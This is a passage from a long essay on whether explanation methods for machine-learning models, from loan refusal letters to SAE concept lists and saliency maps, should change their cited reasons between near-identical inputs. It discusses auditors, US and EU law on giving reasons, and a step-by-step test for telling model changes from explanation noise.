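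Other concepts seem to be graded. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge (2025)* tested whether models can pick the more typical of two members of a category (a robin, for example, is a more typical bird than many others). The best model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, was almost 20 percent more accurate when people strongly preferred one member than when they had only a weak preference. A list of which things are birds would not produce that pattern. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied SAE latents that are active on a large share of tokens. Some track position in the text, and others help regulate how uncertain the model is about the next word. Both quantities come in degrees, so a list that records only whether such a latent is active leaves out most of what the latent measures.

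A model's sharp boundary may not belong to the concept that an explanation names. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured the distances between six models' representations of numbers. Pairs on either side of 10 or 100, where the number of digits changes, were further apart than their sizes alone would predict. There was little such effect around 15 or 150, and no comparable gap between temperatures on either side of the vague line between cold and hot. If a credit model treated 99 and 100 days of late payment differently because of the extra digit, a flip between them could be faithful to the model and still give the applicant no sensible information about credit risk.

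### Vague words

Many concepts that explanations cite, such as "high debt" or "short credit history", have no agreed boundary. Philosophers call such terms vague, and vague terms give rise to the sorites paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* illustrates the paradox with the premises that a one-day-old human is a child and that anyone who is a child on one day is still a child the next. Together, these premises imply that a 100-year-old is a child.

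The second step relies on what the philosopher Crispin Wright called tolerance, the principle that if a vague word applies to one case, it also applies to any case that differs only slightly. A ban on all flips is a tolerance principle for explanations, and it fails for the same reason. Applied over many small steps, it forces explanations to cite the same concepts for every input, as in the constant-map argument.

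Timothy Williamson's solution to the sorites paradox is that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. On this view there is a last day of childhood and a lowest debt that counts as high, so an accurate description must change abruptly somewhere. That would extend the argument for flips to almost every concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) notes that even supporters find the view intuitively implausible. The view would also be of limited use to an auditor, who could never tell whether a flip happened in the right place.

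Williamson adds that we can know something is blue only if things very slightly different in colour are blue too. This principle is useful whether or not the boundaries are sharp. Unlike tolerance, it creates no paradox, because the neighbouring shade has to be blue but nobody has to know that it is. By the same reasoning, a letter that cites "high debt" for an applicant just over the line may be true, but only by luck, which is another reason to report the safe distance alongside the citation.

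Many other philosophers think that borderline cases are real and not just a gap in our knowledge. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* contrasts a fixed threshold for "tall" with the smooth curve that results if the threshold varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. On the curve, "tall" applies to a man of 175 cm with probability 0.16 and to a man of 185 cm with probability 0.84, and each centimetre near the middle adds about 0.08. An explanation could report this probability and would then never jump. If it prints "tall" for one man and omits the word for another who is a millimetre shorter, the jump comes from the wording, so the discreteness of concepts doesn't justify it.

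The argument for flips is strongest for concepts with a stipulated boundary. Lawmakers avoid the vagueness of "child" by writing "under eighteen". A lender can do the same by citing "debt above 40 percent of income" instead of "high debt", provided its model uses that threshold. A model's own boundaries are also easier to find than those of ordinary words, which depend on how a whole population uses them. Anyone with access to a trained network can look for the points where its response changes, as in the plateau experiments.

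### Where flips should occur if the argument is right

The argument justifies flips only where the model's computation crosses the boundary of a concept. Across the 50 blends in Janiak and colleagues' experiment, an explanation method that tracks discrete concepts should therefore give the same citation where the model's response is flat and change it around the jump. If the citation changes at 20 of the 50 steps while the model's response jumps once, most of those flips would have to be justified on other grounds.

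A flip can be warranted even when the decision stays the same. The 17-year-old's loan was refused both times, and a language model can produce the same next word on both sides of a jump in its activations. But the flip has to coincide with a change in the computation.

Flips in a short list of concepts are defensible only if they reflect boundaries that substantially affect the later computation, and such boundaries are much rarer than changes in individual gates. Janiak and colleagues found that hundreds or thousands of internal gates changed sign between two dissimilar prompts, while the model seemed to cross only one boundary between stable regions. A defender of frequent flips might count every gate as a concept, so that nearly any flip could match a real change inside the network. But a faithful explanation would then have to report all of those gates, and a list of five or ten concepts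 would miss almost every change.

In most of the models tested, real activations tend to lie on plateaus, where small disturbances have little effect. (Janiak and colleagues reported Gemma as an exception, though Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.) So we can't explain frequent flips by saying that a model uses so many concepts that every input must be near the edge of one. A worst-case search may still find a short route from a plateau to a boundary, but the model's computation should then change at that boundary. If small random changes to almost any input flip the cited concepts while the model's response barely changes, discrete concepts cannot account for the flips.

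When a latent switches off and its concept drops out of an SAE concept list, the model may not be changing what it does. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found that artificial activations built from SAE latents lacked the plateaus that surround real ones. The latents evidently miss something about how the model's stable regions are arranged.

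## The case against flips: how they mislead an auditor

Even a warranted flip can mislead someone who reads only some of the explanations. Suppose a regulator sends an auditor to find out why a lender refused 10,000 people last year. She draws 100 refusal letters at random, compares each with its file, and finds them all accurate. From these she infers how the model treats different kinds of applicant. For example, she concludes that it refuses people with middling incomes and heavy debts because of their income and debt. Then she signs off on the model.

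The auditor's conclusion covers thousands of files she never read. She assumes that an applicant very similar to one in her sample would have received much the same letter. If the cited concepts flip between near-identical files, that assumption is false, and her description of the model can be wrong even if every letter she checked was accurate for its own file.

In the loan example, the letter left out credit history, although its score was only 0.01 below that of debt, and the clerk's correction was enough to put it in. An auditor who read the letter without that correction could easily conclude that credit history hardly matters in refusals of this kind. Seeing the scores would have helped her avoid the mistake of treating an omitted factor as unimportant.

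The auditor can still learn something from the sample even if explanations flip. If none of the 100 letters cites the applicant's postcode, she can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 3 percent of all the letters cite it. This holds however erratic the explanation method is, because it depends only on random sampling. But 3 percent of 10,000 is still 300 people. To say what kinds of applicant they might be, she has to generalise from individual files to similar ones, and flips make that unreliable. Engineers who monitor a language model through a few SAE latents generalise in the same way, which is why Li and colleagues' results prompted warnings about monitoring.

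Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested a closely related inference on US credit bureau data. They used explanation tools to pick four factors for each of 3,000 applicants whom a model had refused. They then looked for other applicants who were as similar as possible on those factors, and checked whether the model refused them too. For complex models, tools that picked the factors with the largest SHAP values did well, because the model accepted only 4 percent of the similar applicants on average. With tools based on LIME it accepted 28 percent, not much better than the 33 percent for four factors chosen at random.

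So some citations support conclusions about similar applicants. But the test checked only the neighbours' decisions, not their letters, so a neighbour whom the model refused for entirely different reasons would still count as a success.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody is trying to mislead the auditor. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative contexts, where everyone wants the same thing, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. Developers debugging their own model are in a cooperative context, as is a company building a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. A bank and an applicant who suspects discrimination are in an adversarial one. The bank knows that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge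 the decision, so it has little incentive to give a revealing one.

A flip can be useful to developers. They can look at both citations and the scores behind them and learn that two factors are nearly tied, but the applicant sees only the citation the bank sends.

The bank can influence that citation without saying anything false. Bordt and colleagues point out that the bank chooses the explanation method and its settings, the model (often from several that are about equally accurate), and sometimes the group of people the method compares the applicant with. On a standard set of German loan records, they found more than 100 different explanations per applicant, each describing a change to the file that would have reversed the decision. They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so an outsider can't show that the bank picked the wrong explanation. Researchers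 have also manipulated explanation methods to hide a model's bias, but the argument doesn't depend on this.

Shanklin and colleagues are less pessimistic. They agree that the word "faithful" leaves many choices open, but think the purpose of an explanation can settle some of them. A refusal letter explains why the lender didn't approve the loan, so they favour comparing the applicant with people close to the pass mark.

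A regulator could require this, though it would still leave the lender some choice. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, the two reference groups that often produced different leading reasons both consisted of people who had only just passed. One simulated applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit. The two comparisons divided the gap in risk score very differently:

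| Reference group | Total gap | Late payments | Revolving credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad sample of people who just passed | 1.76 | 1.87 | −0.07 |
| People who just passed and had more similar records | 1.75 | 0.61 | 1.14 |

A factor can contribute more than the total gap because other factors offset it. On average, people in the broad sample used as much of their credit as the applicant did, so credit use explained none of the gap. Everyone in the other group also had late payments, but they used only 27 percent of their credit. This extreme case was picked because the change was so large, but the lender could still have defended either letter.

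The citation can also change when the lender runs the same software again. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, held the model and the applicant fixed and changed the random sample of other people's records that SHAP uses for comparison. On one large credit dataset, with a neural network and 100 comparison records, two runs ranked different features first 43 percent of the time. A more refined sampling method reduced this to 32 percent. On two smaller datasets, the most common top feature ranked first in about 96 to 97 percent of runs. These changes are part of the noise floor, not flips, but an applicant who receives one letter doesn't know how many times the lender ran the software.

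Flips can show where a lender has this kind of freedom. When the last cited score is close to the first uncited one, anything that moves the scores can change the citation, whether it is a corrected date, a new reference group or a new random sample. So a citation that flips easily when the input changes will often flip when the method changes too. The exception is when a small input change makes the scores jump, since the gap may then be large.

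Bordt and colleagues recommend that the auditor ignore the lender's explanations. She can check that they relate to the model only if she can submit test cases to it, and then she can look for discrimination in the decisions directly. This is good advice for comparing approval rates between groups. But to learn which factors the model relies on, she has to change them and watch the output, which is much like using an explanation method. Bordt and colleagues accept the resemblance, but say the important thing is that the auditor designs the test. That removes the conflict of interest, but her results could still flip between similar files.

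### Similar applicants, different letters

Flips can also treat people unequally, because a trivial difference between two files can decide who gets a useful hint about an error. Suppose two applicants have almost identical files, and both files wrongly show an old account as overdue. One letter cites income and credit history, so that applicant checks the record and finds the mistake. The other cites income and debt, and the second applicant never looks. Shanklin and colleagues make the same point about omitted factors in general, noting that someone whose file misreports their credit use has no reason to check that entry if the letter doesn't mention it.

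Every cutoff treats some similar people differently, including the pass mark for the loan. A lender with limited money needs a pass mark because it has to refuse somebody, but it could easily add a third reason to a letter. The recourse theorem shows that advice on how to win approval sometimes has to change abruptly between similar applicants, but even then the lender can offer more than one suggestion.

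Frequent flips also make real discrimination harder to detect. Suppose the auditor compares the letters for 100 pairs, each made up of a man and a woman with nearly identical files, and discrimination makes the letters differ in five extra pairs. If near-ties alone would make the letters differ in about 2 pairs, the auditor finds about 7, which is a warning sign. If near-ties would make them differ in about 30, the auditor finds about 35, which is unremarkable because chance alone typically moves the count by about 5 in either direction.

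### Reasons for refusal in US and EU law

US lenders' duty to give reasons dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regulation B implements. Legislators expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. They also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short and to correct errors. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau says the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues cite a further comment on credit scoring systems, which forbids lenders to leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

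That comment counts against the two-reason letter in the loan example. If debt is a principal reason with a score of 0.31, credit history seems to be one too at 0.30. Citing all three would have avoided the flip and kept the letter within the four reasons the CFPB considers helpful.

But these comments set a standard for each letter separately, so a lender can apparently follow the rule and still give similar applicants different reasons. The CFPB also gives two example methods, one comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the pass mark and the other with all applicants, and these can produce different reasons for the same applicant.

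Recent changes have left the duty in place. The CFPB stated in 2022 that it applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms, and withdrew that guidance in 2025 without changing the underlying rule. In April 2026 it amended Regulation B itself. The law firm summary in Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main changes:

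- The regulation no longer supports liability for policies that harm a protected group disproportionately without any intent to discriminate.
- The ban on discouraging people from applying is narrower.
- For-profit lenders face new restrictions on special credit programmes.

None of these is about refusal letters, and the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, as amended from 21 July 2026, still has its section on notifications. NCLC, a US consumer law organisation, reports that a lawsuit to overturn the amendments is pending, but the duty to give reasons is the same whether or not they stand.

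There is little direct evidence of how stable the reasons in these letters are, because studies have mostly varied something other than the applicant's file. Blattner and colleagues varied the explanation tool. For complex models, two tools using the largest SHAP values shared 1.8 of their four factors on average, and two LIME tools shared only 0.3. Real letters usually group technical features under broader headings, and grouping the features by description raised these figures to 2.3 and 1.5. So some of the disagreement was between features an applicant would see as the same reason, although using fewer headings also produces more matches by chance.

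Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, varied the model instead. They trained 100 models on the same 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models predicted about equally well, but features of middling importance changed rank the most. These rankings summarise a whole dataset, so they don't show how many individual letters would change. We also still don't know how often a small correction to a real applicant's file changes the reasons.

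European law was unclear on this when Bordt and colleagues examined the draft AI Act in 2022. The draft required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, but contained no general duty to explain decisions. Article 86 of the Act adopted in 2024 goes further. It lets people ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation when the organisation bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

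Article 86 does not specify how many reasons to give or which explanation method to use, and it does not require similar people to receive similar explanations. Its term "main elements" is as hard to apply as "principal reasons" when two factors are nearly tied.

### Whether people notice flips

An applicant who receives one letter can't see a flip, because seeing one requires comparing explanations. There is very little evidence about what people conclude when explanations of similar cases conflict. The closest studies look at trust in explanations more generally. *Trust Me on This* (2026) showed people pairs of AI-generated answers, one better than the other, and measured how explanations changed their judgements. People's trust did not always match the quality of the answers. Naming the sources behind an answer raised trust most, but only for factual or technical questions.

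*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses a design that could be adapted to study flips. Each participant judges eight AI answers, four of them wrong, under one of five conditions, and earns 25 cents for every correct judgement. Participants also rate how far they trust the system, so the researchers can compare trust with accuracy. A study of flips could show people matching or conflicting explanations for two near-identical cases and ask them to predict the model's behaviour in a third. Conflicting explanations might confuse them or make them rightly cautious. Without such a study, the claim that flips mislead people rests on reasoning about what an auditor would infer.

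### Explanations that never change

The strongest reply to the case against flips is that a lender could avoid them by sending every rejected applicant the same letter. An auditor who read one letter could predict all the others, but she would learn nothing about why the model refused anyone, so stability isn't enough to show that an explanation is faithful.

Milder versions of this problem occur in practice. Hwang and colleagues made SHAP much steadier from run to run by replacing its random sample of comparison records with a few cluster averages. On the large credit dataset, they checked both methods against a reference calculation that used all the training records. For a decision tree, the top three features differed substantially from the reference in 89 percent of comparisons with the cluster averages and 6 percent with the random sample. The cluster averages change the comparison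 group, so the steadier method may be measuring something different rather than simply being wrong. But an auditor who looked only at steadiness would have preferred it without knowing that what it measured had changed.

In a starker example, Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier on breast cancer data until it was 96 percent accurate, then trained the same type of classifier on random labels. The SHAP explanations for the two were hard to tell apart, so an auditor comparing them could miss that one model had learned to recognise cancer and the other had learned from noise.

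This reply shows that stability doesn't make an explanation good, but flips can still do harm. The auditor needs letters that are right about the files in her sample, which the identical letter doesn't give her. She also needs to know how far the letters' reasons extend to similar files, and she can't learn that from an accurate letter that could flip without warning. The lender can solve this without preventing the flip, by describing debt in the letter as a marginal reason or by giving the safe distance. The auditor then knows not to assume that the next applicant's letter will cite debt too.

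## How to tell whether the model or the explanation method flipped

An auditor who sees a citation flip can't tell from the explanations alone what caused it. The model may have computed its answer differently, or the explanation method may have described the same computation differently. Either a flip or no flip can therefore be correct, depending on whether the model's computation changed.

| | Citation changed | Citation did not change |
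|---|---|---|
| **Computation changed** | Warranted flip (correct) | Missed change (error) |
| **Computation did not change** | Unwarranted flip (error) | Steady explanation (correct) |

"Computation" here means the part of the model's working that the explanation describes. Any change to the input alters some number inside the model, so the bottom row would be empty if every number counted. The auditor has to decide in advance how large a change must be to count. In the loan example, correcting a date raised the contribution of credit history from 0.30 to 0.32. The flip from debt to credit history is warranted if she counts every change, but if she ignores changes below 0.05, it is unwarranted and the limit of two reasons caused it.

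### Same answer, different computation

The usual stability test keeps only pairs of inputs that get the same output, and attributes every flip to the explanation method. It relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the prediction assumption, which is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if it reasons similarly. If that is true, a method that gives different explanations for such a pair must be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg identified the assumption in other researchers' tests but took no position on its merit. Researchers still use similar reasoning. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help uncover a model's real reasoning, but grants that the results depend on how faithfulness is measured.

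If a small input change flips the cited concepts but not the model's label, the unchanged label is weak evidence that the model's reasoning also stayed the same. Similar reasoning plausibly leads to similar decisions, but blaming the explanation method for the flip assumes the converse, that similar decisions come from similar reasoning. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, point out that a model choosing between two labels would repeat its answer half the time even if it reasoned at random. They call it a logic trap to blame the explanation method when the model's reasoning may have changed.

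To show that this can happen, they needed a model whose evidence they could see without using an explanation method. They trained one in two stages. An extractor picks 20 percent of the words in a film review, and a classifier that receives only those words decides whether the review is positive. They then searched for synonym substitutions that kept the label the same but changed the selected words as much as possible. When they replaced 10 percent of the words, they found a version with no selected words in common with the original for 31.8 percent of reviews. When they replaced 20 percent, the figure was 50.5 percent. (They counted synonyms as the same word.)

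A faithful explanation of the classifier would have flipped in those cases, so the prediction assumption is false as a general rule. But the experiment doesn't show that most flips are warranted. Ju and colleagues searched for the worst case, and their extractor makes an all-or-nothing choice between words that an ordinary network could weigh together. Also, when a review contains several words of praise, the extractor can use any of them. Switching from one to another changes the evidence but hardly changes the reason a person would give for the verdict.

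Ordinary networks can also change internally while their answers stay the same. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, give a toy example in which a small network still assigns slightly altered points to the same class, but its internal representations of some of them now resemble those of the other class. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, tested models that answer questions about images. Printing a misleading answer on the image changed the model's choice in about 19 percent of trials. In the smallest model, even when the choice stayed the same, the printed answer could move the internal representation almost as far as swapping in an unrelated image would.

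Printed text is not a small change. Slightly shifting the image barely changed the representations (a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction) but still changed the answer in 6 percent of trials, so the size of an internal change is a poor guide to its importance. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025), perturbations that changed the answer moved the activations further on average than those that did not, but for changes to the image this difference shrank in the last layers.

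The direction of an internal change matters as well as its size. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied rewordings that made a language model get a multiple-choice question wrong. They pushed the activations at one internal component back toward those for the original question. This restored the right answer in 16 of 37 cases, while pushes of the same size in random directions restored it in none of 148 attempts. An auditor therefore can't call a flip warranted just because the activations moved a long way.

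### When the network itself is fragile

Ghorbani and colleagues used worst-case searches to make saliency maps flip, but they attribute the flips to the network's fragility, not to a flaw in the method. People often overlook this caveat when citing their results. A gradient map describes the network's sensitivity at one image, so the map for the perturbed image correctly measures the sensitivity at that new image.

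For a small perturbation δ, the gradient changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the network's output. H is a property of the network, not of the explanation method. In a linear model, H is zero, so the gradient is the same for every input. In a strongly curved network, a tiny δ can change the gradient a great deal, and any method that computes the gradient accurately will show that change.

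Whether this excuses the flip depends on whether the explanation is meant to show the model's gradients or the evidence behind its output. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a doctor who uses the map of a scan to decide where to take a biopsy. She probably reads the map as showing which tissue made the model call the scan malignant. If blurring the highlighted tissue doesn't change the model's output for either input, both maps misled her, even if they showed the gradients accurately.

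Shanklin and colleagues make the general point that an explanation alone doesn't determine what it claims. A list of cited words might mean that the model's answer depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "wonderful", and either word alone would make the model call it positive. Then the answer doesn't depend on either one. If the citation flips from one word to the other, both citations are true as claims about what is enough to produce the answer, but false as claims about what it depends on. The auditor has to decide which claim she is testing before she can classify any flips.

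Researchers have tried to allow for fragile networks by changing the stability score. Agarwal and colleagues divide the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the model's internal representation, and take the largest ratio among many small perturbations. A high ratio means the explanation changed proportionally much more than the representation did, which can indicate an unwarranted flip. But, as with other stability scores, explanations that never change score best.

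*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) counts two inputs as similar only if the model's raw scores for the predicted class are also similar. Its measure ranked explanation methods in the same order for well-trained and badly trained models, whereas an older sensitivity measure did not. On one image dataset, the older measure ranked integrated gradients last for the good model and fourth for the bad one. Requiring similar scores is stricter than requiring the same label, but it still checks only the model's output. The paper's examples also allow the raw score to differ by up to 5, which could change the odds of the predicted class by a factor of nearly 150.

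Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always diverge on some inputs, and a single counterexample is little evidence of how useful the method is. They propose judging faithfulness by degree, for particular tasks and regions of input. The test below therefore measures the rate of each kind of error instead of giving a pass or fail.

### Step 1: choose the perturbations

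The perturbations should match how the explanation will be used. A lender worried about clerical mistakes should test the kinds of corrections its clerks make. The stability index from Sengupta and colleagues averages over realistic changes and leaves out worst-case ones. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) also records the largest change in the sample, because a single large deviation can matter in a high-stakes setting even when the average looks acceptable. If someone has a motive to manipulate the explanation, the tester should search for the worst case.

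The categories can overlap. *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) replaces a limited number of words with synonyms, so the edited text reads almost naturally, and keeps the change in the model's output score below a set limit. But it chooses the synonyms that reorder the explanation most. The results show how much deliberately chosen synonyms can change an explanation, and probably overstate how much everyday edits do.

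A change that looks small to a person may still change the model's prediction. Kiourti and colleagues added random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to copies of an image, and the model misclassified about half of them. At 0.06, it misclassified 85 percent.

Ju and colleagues suggest leaving out low-confidence predictions, or using a model trained to resist adversarial inputs, whose reasoning is more likely to stay the same between similar inputs. This is sensible for comparing explanation methods, but an auditor has to test the model that the lender actually uses, including on applicants for whom its confidence is low.

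### Step 2: measure the noise floor

The tester next runs the explanation method repeatedly on unchanged inputs and records how often two runs give different citations. This noise floor is zero for some methods. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) notes that SHAP always gives the same explanation for a given logistic regression model, while LIME varies from run to run. When the noise floor is zero, the input change caused every flip, but the flips may still be unwarranted.

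The noise floor depends on the settings. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured it at the exact budgets used in its experiments, including 5,000 perturbed samples per LIME explanation. A tester who measures the floor with 5,000 samples and the flips with 500 will attribute some of the extra noise to the input change.

A test of whether the model or the explanation method flipped has to compare which concepts are cited, not just their scores. Hwang and colleagues show two SHAP runs on the same credit model and applicant that share none of their top three reasons. They warn that measures based on score size can make explanations look stable despite such disagreements.

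A handful of runs may be too few. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), estimates for LIME and SHAP changed little with more runs, but on one dataset five runs made the features look easier to tell apart than they were. For circuits, the tester also has to separate the estimator's noise from real differences between prompts. Méloux and colleagues found that an edge's true effect varies widely across prompts and that gradient-based estimates amplify this variation.

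### Step 3: count the flips

The tester now explains both inputs in every pair and counts the flips, using the same settings and definition of a flip as for the noise floor. If the explanation is a letter with two reasons, any change of reason might count as a flip. If it is a set of 1,000 pixels, the tester might count a flip only when the overlap between the two sets falls below a limit chosen beforehand.

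Using the same random seed for both inputs removes some noise from the comparison, but the result may hold only for that seed, so the tester should repeat the comparison with others. If a method cites debt in 95 of 100 runs on the first input and credit history in 95 of 100 runs on the second, noise is not a plausible cause of the difference.

### Step 4: test the computation independently

The tester needs evidence about the model that doesn't come from the explanation method. The most direct way to get it is to change one item, leave the rest alone, and measure how much the output changes. If the citation flipped from item A to item B, the tester does this for both items on both inputs.

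Testing only the concept that the explanation stopped citing can miss a real change in what the model's decision depends on. For example, an applicant's refusal letter might cite her age the day before she turns 18 and her low income the day after. Raising the age on her application wouldn't get her approved on either day, because her income is too low. Raising her income would reveal the change, because it would have no effect while she is 17 but would get her approved once she is 18.

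However, the result of an intervention test can depend on which intervention is used. Ju and colleagues point out that measuring a word's importance by deleting it is itself an explanation method, so the test may only measure how much two methods agree. They compared three methods on film reviews, one that deletes words, one that replaces them and one that pads out unimportant words. Each method came first when the test used the same operation as the method. The tester should therefore choose an intervention that fits the explanation's claim and, where possible, avoid the operation that the explanation method uses.

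Deleting words can also leave broken sentences unlike anything in the model's training data. Yin and colleagues instead keep every word and look for the smallest change to the cited words' numerical representations that alters the prediction. They assume that the more those words matter, the smaller this change should be. Some methods that did well on deletion tests did poorly on this one, so a flip that passes both tests is better supported than one that passes only one.

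Hu and colleagues found that inserting part of one input's internal state into the model's run on another input did not reproduce the full effect of changing the input, even after they improved their estimate of the inserted part's effect. The rest of the computation still reflected the old input. So when an insertion at one component fails, something may still have changed elsewhere in the model.

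A tester can also swap the explanations, applying each input's citation to the other input and checking which citation does better on each. If the flip is warranted, each citation should do better on its own input. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a similar test for pairs of models. If two models have different top features, each should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. If both citations do equally well on both inputs, the flip is not evidence of a change in the model.

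A swap test needs a control, because its measure might give good scores to any citation. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) replaced explanations with shuffled and random versions to confirm that its measure depended on their content. A tester can likewise replace the cited items with randomly chosen ones. If the random items score as well as the real citations, the swap test can't classify anything.

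The tester can also try the explanation method on a model built with a known rule, such as one that checks age before income. The tester then knows the right citation for every input and can easily count errors. Ju and colleagues' two-stage model allows only part of this check, because it shows which words reach the classifier but not how the classifier uses them. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming that a model is transparent because its designers intended it to be. A method that works on a simple rule may still fail on a large network.

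The test depends on the type of explanation. For an SAE concept list, the tester can train a probe (a small classifier) to detect the concept directly in the activations. For a circuit, the tester can check whether the circuit found on one set of prompts still works on the other set.

Running a second explanation method takes less work but gives much weaker evidence. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared maps of chest X-rays before and after further training of three networks. With one mapping method, InceptionV3 had the steadiest maps, with an average Jaccard index of 0.78 against 0.70 for DenseNet201. With another method, DenseNet201 scored higher than InceptionV3, 0.69 to 0.64. The maps changed because of training rather than new inputs, but the reversed ranking shows why an auditor shouldn't attribute instability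 to the model after using only one method. If two methods flip together, a change in the model is more likely, though the methods may share a flaw.

### Step 5: classify each pair

A flip is warranted if the independent test finds a relevant change and the new citation fits it. It is unwarranted if the test finds no such change and was sensitive enough to detect one. Otherwise, the tester should leave the flip unclassified.

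Input pairs whose citations stayed the same also need testing, because the explanation method may have missed a change in the model's computation. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) proposes testing with adversarial edits that mislead the model. These edits are useful because when a deterministic model's output changes, its computation must have changed somewhere. An unchanged citation can still be correct in these cases. For example, a small drop in income can turn an approval into a refusal while income remains the most important factor.

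### An invented example

Suppose an auditor tests 200 pairs of loan files. The model refuses both applicants in every pair, and the letters differ in 60 pairs. When she runs the method twice on the same file, the letters differ 12 percent of the time, so she would expect noise alone to produce 24 differences in 200 pairs. She intervenes on the model in all 60 flipped pairs and confirms a relevant change in 10. (All of these numbers are invented.)

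She can conclude that changing the input affects the letters, because there are 36 more flips than noise would explain. If she measured the noise floor on 200 separate pairs of runs, the margin of error is about 16 flips either way, so the excess is unlikely to be chance. She can also say that at least some flips are warranted, provided her intervention rarely shows a change where there is none.

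She can't conclude that the other 50 flips are unwarranted. She would expect noise to cause about 24 of the 60, but she doesn't know which ones, and noise might have caused some of the 10 confirmed flips anyway. That leaves roughly 26 to 36 flips that neither noise nor a confirmed change explains. They could be unwarranted, or they could reflect real changes that the intervention missed.

To narrow this down, she can test the intervention on a model whose rule is known. Suppose it detects half of the real changes there and wrongly reports a change in 5 percent of the pairs without one. If it performs equally well on the lender's model, 10 confirmations suggest that about 16 of the 60 flips were warranted, because it would confirm 8 of those 16 and about 2 of the other 44. Most of the flips would then have come from the explanation method.

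She still knows nothing about missed changes, because she hasn't tested the 140 pairs whose letters stayed the same. Suppose she intervenes on half of them and finds 7 where she can confirm a change that should have altered the letter. That suggests about 14 such pairs among all 140, more than the 10 she confirmed among the flips. Making the letters steadier could then make this method worse, since it already misses more of these changes than it reports.

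If the 200 pairs came from ordinary clerical corrections, none of these rates carries over to a worst-case search.

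## Testing saliency maps

The result of a saliency map test depends heavily on whether the tester uses random or worst-case perturbations, and on how the tester compares the maps from before and after the perturbation. It also depends on how the explanation method computes its scores, because some methods' scores can jump where others change smoothly.

### Where each method can jump

A plain gradient map jumps whenever a ReLU unit switches on or off. Between switches, the network is linear and the map stays the same, but a large network has so many units that even a tiny perturbation can switch some of them.

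Integrated gradients avoids most of these jumps by averaging the gradient along a path from the reference image to the input. If a unit switches on partway along the path, a small change to the input moves the switching point only slightly, so the average also changes only slightly. The scores can still jump if the change switches a unit on or off along the whole path. Suppose the reference image is black and a unit subtracts the second of two pixels from the first. With pixel values of 0.50 and 0.49, the unit is on along the whole path, and the pixels' scores are 0.50 and −0.49. Swapping the two values turns the unit off along the whole path, so both scores become zero, although the unit's output falls only from 0.01 to 0.

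For images, LIME usually makes its altered copies by dividing the picture into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) and hiding random sets of them. A small change to the image can move the patch boundaries, which gives some pixels the score of a different patch. LIME also tends to cite only a few patches, so a whole patch enters or leaves the explanation at once.

### The first searches for flips

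Ghorbani and colleagues tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small network, classified correctly. DeepLIFT passes scores back through the network by comparing each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image. The predicted label stayed the same throughout.

The first test randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000, for every saliency method tested. The second test searched for worst-case perturbations of the same size, using 300 small steps that each aimed to change the map further. These perturbations changed the maps more than the random ones did, and integrated gradients was the most robust method.

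One search lowered the scores of the original top pixels, while another moved the map's centre of mass. Both reduced the overlap by similar amounts, but the changes from the second looked larger to people. A third search shifted the map towards a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, it moved the most salient area to a cloud above the truck, and the network still recognised the truck.

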